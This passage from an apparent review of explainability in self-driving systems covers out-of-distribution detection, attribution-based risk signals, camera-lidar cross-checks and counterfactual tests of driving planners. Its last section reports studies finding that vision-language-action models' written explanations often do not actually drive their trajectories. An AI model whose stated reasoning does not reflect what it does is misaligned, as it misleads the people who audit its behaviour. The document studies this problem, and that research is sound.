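$$x' = x + \epsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Every pixel value changes by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the detector's loss $J$. Like gradient saliency, SAFE uses a gradient with respect to the pixels, but it does so only in training and needs just the features on the road.

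Wilson and colleagues tested SAFE with a Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K, a driving dataset. They set the threshold so that 95% of detections of familiar objects passed. SAFE then passed 16% of detections of unfamiliar objects in OpenImages photos and 33% in COCO photos. When they used the detector's highest class probability instead of SAFE, 79% and 81% passed.

Some of this advantage may come from the difference between street scenes and everyday photographs rather than from the objects themselves. PASCAL VOC and COCO both contain everyday photographs. When the detector was trained on PASCAL VOC and the unfamiliar objects came from COCO, SAFE ranked a random unfamiliar detection as more suspicious than a familiar one 80% of the time, compared with 83% for the class probability. But SAFE clearly beat the class probability when the unfamiliar objects came from OpenImages, so image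 style can't be the whole explanation.

False alarms are another problem. If 5% of familiar detections fail the test, a street scene with 20 such detections produces one false alarm per frame on average, and a car can't brake for each of them. SAFE also cannot flag a pedestrian the detector missed, because it scores only the boxes the detector has produced.

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use attribution as a warning signal for three end-to-end planners, which turn images from six cameras into a trajectory. Their method searches for image regions that reproduce the planned trajectory when visible and change it when hidden, much as Visual Precision Search does for a bounding box. To save time, it ranks large groups of regions first and then the regions within each group.

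Three statistics summarise the attribution map. The first, entropy, is low when a few places hold most of the attribution. If four regions share it equally, the entropy is 1.39, but if one region has 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. The other two measure how widely the attribution spreads within each camera image and how unevenly it is divided among the cameras. Yang and colleagues expected a planner that relies on very little of the scene to be more fragile.

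Together, the statistics ranked a random trajectory with a collision as riskier than one without about 77% of the time for each planner, and 76% to 78% of the time on scenes not used for fitting. Ranking by the number, spread and camera balance of visible objects was right only 55% to 64% of the time, so the maps reflect more than how busy the street is. Flagging the riskiest 10% of samples caught about 40% of the trajectories with the largest errors, four times as many as flagging at random.

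This is good evidence that attribution can carry information about errors, though the "collisions" are overlaps between a planned path and recorded obstacles, not crashes. The method is still far from usable as an alarm. At the same 10% level, it would miss about 60% of the worst trajectories, and computing one map took between 174 and 1,270 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h would travel at least 1.9 kilometres. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't monitor a car in real time. A carmaker would also want to compare it with the spread of several plausible trajectories from the same planner, which takes much less computation.

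### Checking one sensor against another

A camera-lidar comparison has an advantage over SAFE because the second detector can supply a box for an object that the first one missed. In the nuScenes results of Cao and colleagues, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects within 10 metres, and the lidar detector found 72% of those. Beyond 50 metres, the lidar detector found only 24% of the objects the camera detector missed.

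The two detectors also tend to miss the same objects. Overall, the camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both would miss 21% of objects, but the actual share was 31.2%. Distance explains some of this gap, but even within 10 metres both missed 5.2%, compared with the 2.9% expected if misses were independent. Comparing the two lists of detections can't reveal objects that both detectors missed, although a detector that combines the raw features might find some. The study's figures also don't measure how often a disagreement would come from a false detection.

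Failure analysis can help on the road if most of the work happens beforehand. Cao and colleagues used their results to map how reliable each sensor is at a given distance, direction and density of lidar points. Consulting the map added 0.5 milliseconds per frame and raised the average precision of BEVFusion, a camera-lidar detector, from 68.5 to 69.6. The same extra training without the map raised it to 68.8. The gain from the map was not statistically significant for the most adaptive of the four detectors tested.

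### Does the plan still depend on the detections?

Even a perfect detector would leave many driving errors in place, so explaining a detection explains only part of what the car does. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of all objects in view and let them drive for 16 seconds at a time in simulation. One planner avoided collisions, rule violations and other failures in 89.7% of cases, and the other in 56.8%. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compared two systems with nearly identical perception modules and found driving scores of 61.4 and 44.3.

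In an end-to-end system, the plan may not use a particular detection. This is fairly easy to test in the end-to-end planner *SparseDrive* because its planning part receives features for the 50 most confident detections. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) sets the features of one detected road user to zero and measures how the planned path changes, which requires rerunning only the planning part. If erasing the woman at the kerb leaves the path unchanged, the car had detected her but was not responding to her. A heat map for her box could not show this. The zeroed features may change the path simply because they are unusual input, so an engineer should compare the change with that from erasing an irrelevant object.

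For networks without such a list, researchers can erase the object from the camera images. In *What Do They See?*, Panda (2026) did this in 210 nuScenes scenes to test Alpamayo 1, a driving model that also writes out its reasoning. Vehicles and pedestrians in the car's path had the most influence, and traffic lights had a large effect for their size. But the model sometimes reacted strongly to objects a human driver would consider irrelevant. *Driving the Wrong Way* likewise found that learned correlations with no causal basis often affect the predictions of end-to-end models.

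Features inside the network may eventually help to explain such reactions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a simple planner with one camera. A small add-on that used the autoencoders' features reduced the error in choosing a trajectory by 3.44%, a larger reduction than an equivalent add-on achieved without them. This suggests that the features contain useful information, but they do not yet explain why a car ignored a pedestrian.

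### When the car writes its own explanation

Vision-language-action models take in camera images, write a short text about the scene and output a trajectory. A sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian" is much easier to read than a heat map, but it is an explanation only if the pedestrian actually affected the trajectory.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) raised doubts about this. It reported that training such models without written reasoning barely changed their planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered the scores a great deal. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested already trained models more directly. They rewrote a model's text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had it compute a new trajectory from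 the same images. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning from the change in trajectory, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

In AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text had about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had about 16%. These models depended on having some text, but largely not on its content. Changing the meaning affected Alpamayo-1.5 more, with 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

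Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction in the original text with the side on which the trajectory ended. The two agreed in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5. The second figure may understate agreement, because Alpamayo often describes small shifts within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right still ends up on the right. AutoVLA's text usually matched the trajectory, even though changing the text's meaning had little effect on the trajectory. Both probably follow from the same images and driving instructions, so the text can describe a manoeuvre accurately without causing it.

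In a further test, the researchers erased the object named in the text, along with its shadow and reflections. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new trajectory did not always follow the new text.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error (−0.1), but with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with contradictory texts, and Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory did not change. The study by Manalu and colleagues is better evidence because it covers hundreds of scenes, and it suggests that the reasoning has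 a weak influence on the trajectory.

A crash investigator who finds "slowing for the pedestrian" in a car's log should treat it as a hypothesis. The investigator could test it by erasing the pedestrian from the recorded images, rerunning the same software version, and checking whether the trajectory changes.
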